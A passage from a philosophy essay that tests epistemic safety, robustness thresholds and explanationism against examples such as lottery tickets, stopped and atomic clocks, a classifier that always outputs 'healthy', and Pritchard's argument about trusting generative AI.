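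It is also hard to say what makes one error closer than another. Two lottery draws differ in many ways, since each ball takes a different path through the machine. Pritchard counts these differences as small because nothing out of the ordinary has to happen for the draw to come out differently. By that standard, an error caused by camera noise is close too, which was also a problem for normality accounts.

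### Showing that success was no fluke

People also appeal to robustness to explain why a system succeeds. *Safety, Explanation, Iteration*, by the philosopher Daniel Greco, gives an account of why such an appeal can be informative, even though it can sound circular to say that a classifier is right about one picture because it is right about most pictures like it.

His first example is a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a basin. One could explain this by calculating its path from the point where someone dropped it. A better explanation uses general principles about gravity and energy to show that the marble would have ended up there from any starting point above the basin. Someone who has only the first explanation might think the result was a fluke.

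Greco connects this with knowledge through successful action. Suppose Alice believes, out of sheer optimism, that a train runs from the station near her hotel to the Colosseum. She is right and gets there. Her belief is unsafe because in some relevant case there is no such train and she does not reach the Colosseum. Her success is therefore not robust, and we cannot explain it well. In general, if the cases that matter for safety are among those that matter for explanation, an action based on an unsafe belief succeeds only by luck. If the two sets only overlap considerably, a looser connection still holds.

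Both of Greco's definitions of robustness require success in every relevant case. Replacing "every" with a threshold weakens his argument. If Alice had checked a timetable that is wrong one time in a hundred, her belief would be false in some relevant case, but her arrival would hardly be a fluke. A threshold explains why we should have expected her to succeed, but not how she avoided the 1% of cases where the timetable is wrong. If those errors had a common cause, such as a strike, we could add that nobody was on strike that day. If they were scattered at random, we could only say that she was slightly lucky.

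If we dropped the marble from a thousand places and it always ended up at the bottom, we would know that the result is robust, but we would not have explained it. The explanation is gravity and the shape of the basin. Similarly, a high score for probabilistic robustness is evidence that a classifier's success has some general explanation, but does not identify it.

Sometimes the explanation has little to do with the classifier. Vandenburgh points out that if only 2% of patients have a disease, a program will usually be right if it rarely reports the disease. A program that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right for 98% of patients, and if the same proportion of nearby cases are healthy, it is right for 98% of those too. It therefore passes a 95% threshold even though its output doesn't depend on the patient.

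He compares this with a hypothetical court case about a bus crash. A company that runs 80% of the buses in a city is probably responsible, but this figure alone does not seem enough to hold it liable. Strict safety excludes both beliefs if the patient could easily have been ill and the bus could easily have belonged to another company. The threshold version excludes the belief about the patient only if the threshold is above 98%, and the belief about the bus only if it is above 80%.

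### Relevant to whom?

Greco's two definitions select cases differently. The first requires success in all cases near the actual one, so the set of cases changes with the actual case. In the second, the context of the question fixes a single set. Greco prefers the second, and one of his reasons concerns a baker, Jayden, who notices that his muffins lack salt, takes the salt from the right jar and bakes a better batch.

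If we ask how Jayden knew what was missing, we consider cases in which the muffins lacked sugar or baking soda. If we ask how he found the salt, we consider cases in which someone has mislabelled the jars. No single ordering of cases by nearness suits both questions. If he has an excellent palate but never checks what is in a jar, his success looks well founded when we ask the first question and lucky when we ask the second.

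Greco's other reason involves a game in which students each write down the name of an American state and win $10 if they all choose the same one. They cannot communicate, and the state they are in does not count. If their professor announces to the class that she grew up in Maine, it is easy to explain why they all write "Maine", but their agreement would be surprising if she had whispered this to each student as a secret.

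The nearness definition rules out the explanation many philosophers give for the difference, which is that after the announcement, everyone knows about Maine, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The chain argument applies to repeated knowledge too. Even if no error is nearby, there may be one near a nearby case, and enough such steps can reach any possible error. A single fixed set avoids the problem because taking another step never leads out of it.

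For classifiers, a requirement over a fixed set of inputs is redundant because it only limits the error rate on that set. That error rate may still be useful, for instance as a measure of how well a network recognizes stop signs in the rain, but it doesn't show whether a given output on a rainy day is fragile or stable.

### Believing something because it is true

The program that always outputs "healthy" suggests a more radical criticism, that robustness was never what mattered. In *Knowledge Is Believing Something Because It's True* (2022), Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin defend explanationism, the view that to know something is to believe it because it is true. They argue that modalists, who define knowledge by conditions such as safety and sensitivity, mistake a symptom of knowledge for knowledge itself. A belief held because it is true will usually also be true in nearby cases, but it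 need not be.

Explanationism easily handles the stopped clock, which shows 8:14 because it stopped at that time, whatever the time is now. It applies equally well to the X-ray network that outputs "Covid" because of the space above a patient's shoulders. Neither example requires us to decide how far the nearby cases extend.

Two kinds of example suggest that safety and knowledge are distinct. The first is a safe belief that is not knowledge. Pritchard himself describes a man who consults a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random. Whenever he looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room's temperature matches the reading. All his beliefs about the temperature are true, and would still be true in the nearby cases. But the temperature follows the thermometer, when it should be the other way round. Pritchard concludes that knowledge also requires a true belief to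 result from the person's ability.

The second kind of example is knowledge without safety. Bogardus describes a perfectly working atomic clock, the most accurate in the world. A radioactive substance next to it could decay at any moment and stop the clock, but has not decayed yet. When a woman reads the correct time from the clock, she seems to know the time, although her belief could easily have been false.

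Dacela (2019), in *Are Modal Conditions Necessary for Knowledge?*, classifies this as a case where the method's reliability is unstable. In his view, safety and sensitivity fail when the links between a person's evidence, her belief and the facts hold in the actual case but not in nearby ones. He does not think a better ordering of possible worlds can solve this problem. He also points out that the conditions become trivial if the criterion for closeness is so strict that only exact copies of the actual world meet it, because every true belief would then be safe.

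A threshold gives a more plausible result for the atomic clock if the clock is unlikely to stop. Suppose the substance has a 1% chance of stopping it before the woman looks. Her belief is then true in about 99% of nearby cases, so a 95% threshold lets her know the time. But a threshold that low also lets the ticket-holder know that she has lost. If we use the inner zone to rule out knowledge in the lottery case, it will also rule out knowledge in the clock case, unless we can explain why a winning draw is a closer possibility than the decay of an atom.

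Modalists can also insist that the woman does not know the time, since she was lucky that the clock was still working. Or they can restrict which cases count. *Modal Virtue Epistemology* (Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese, 2020) considers only worlds where conditions are normal for the task. A radioactive substance beside a clock is not normal, so its decay need not count against the belief. The difficulty is then to decide what counts as normal, which was already hard for classifiers.

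One reply to explanationism is that the word "because" may already involve modal facts. Greco quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance is central to Woodward's account of explanation. If a good explanation depends on what would happen under changes, explanationism still relies on modal facts. Explanationists can respond that it matters which modal facts these are. A clock's reading can depend on the time in the right way now, even if something might soon destroy that dependence.

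This response seems right about the clock, and it suggests a different way to tolerate errors, one that needs no threshold. The network's output on an altered photograph of a panda matters only if it is evidence of what produced the output on the original. If the network recognized the animal, a user could know that the picture shows a panda even though the network would have misclassified a slightly different picture.

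A network's output depends on thousands of pixel values, some from the animal and some from its background, and explanationism does not specify how large a part the animal must play. To find out how large a part it does play, researchers change the picture and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their X-rays. An inspector therefore has to rely on modal facts, meaning facts about what the network would output if the picture were different, even if they are only symptoms of knowledge.

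### How much error Pritchard's standard allows

Pritchard's recent paper applies safety to generative AI systems. He argues that these systems cannot deserve the trust we place in people, because they do not believe the information they present. He then asks whether they deserve the trust we place in a parachute or a car. This kind of trust is mostly reliance, which is appropriate only if the outcome could not easily fail to occur.

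He distinguishes this from reliability, which he defines as a high probability of success. His example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. The parachute is reliable, but nobody should trust it. He argues that the same is true of generative AI. It usually provides accurate information because it was trained to imitate good answers, but it sometimes produces made-up facts and sources. In his view, this shows that it is indifferent to the truth and will easily give false answers. Someone who believes a claim only because such a system produced it therefore does not know it, even if it is true, but can still acquire knowledge by checking the claim independently.

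The parachute is not a clear example, because most people would refuse any parachute with a 1% chance of failure. Comparing it with a second kind that also opens on 99% of jumps separates fragility from frequency. One in a hundred parachutes of the second kind has a broken cord, and the rest open with a wide safety margin. A jumper with a sound parachute of the second kind is safe in Pritchard's sense, whereas a jumper with the first kind never is. But someone who cannot inspect the cord faces a 1% risk either way. Two classifiers can differ in the same way, if one has errors spread over all inputs and the other has errors concentrated on a few. The difference matters if we can identify the bad inputs or parachutes.

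Whether a system is indifferent to the truth does not determine how easily it makes errors. Pritchard notes that a thermometer cannot present information that it believes to be true, yet a good thermometer is a safe source. Conversely, a sincere witness may be wrong half the time. The way a system produces its answers may give us reason to expect errors, but we would still need to find out how easily they occur, which could vary by topic. A system may never get the capital of France wrong but often invent legal citations.

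Pritchard does not name an acceptable error rate, but his treatment of the lottery suggests that hardly any error is acceptable when it depends only on chance. Suppose that a language model draws its words at random and gives the wrong capital for Vanuatu once in 1,000 attempts. A different draw is all it takes for the model to answer wrongly, just as a different draw is all it takes for a lottery ticket to win. If a chance of one in ten million makes the ticket-holder's belief unsafe, a chance of one in 1,000 surely makes the model an unsafe source on this question.

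His other examples are more permissive. He says parachutes have a reserve so that they could not easily fail to open. If each of two parachutes opened 99% of the time, independently of the other, both would still fail on one jump in 10,000. Respected newspapers sometimes make mistakes, and so do users who check what a model has told them, but he accepts both as possible routes to knowledge.

No single error rate fits all these verdicts, since one failure in 10,000 may be acceptable for parachutes while one in ten million is too many for a lottery ticket. An inspector who adopted Pritchard's standard would have to judge how small a change in circumstances would produce each kind of error. She could not determine this from the error rate, and two inspectors with the same test results might disagree about it.
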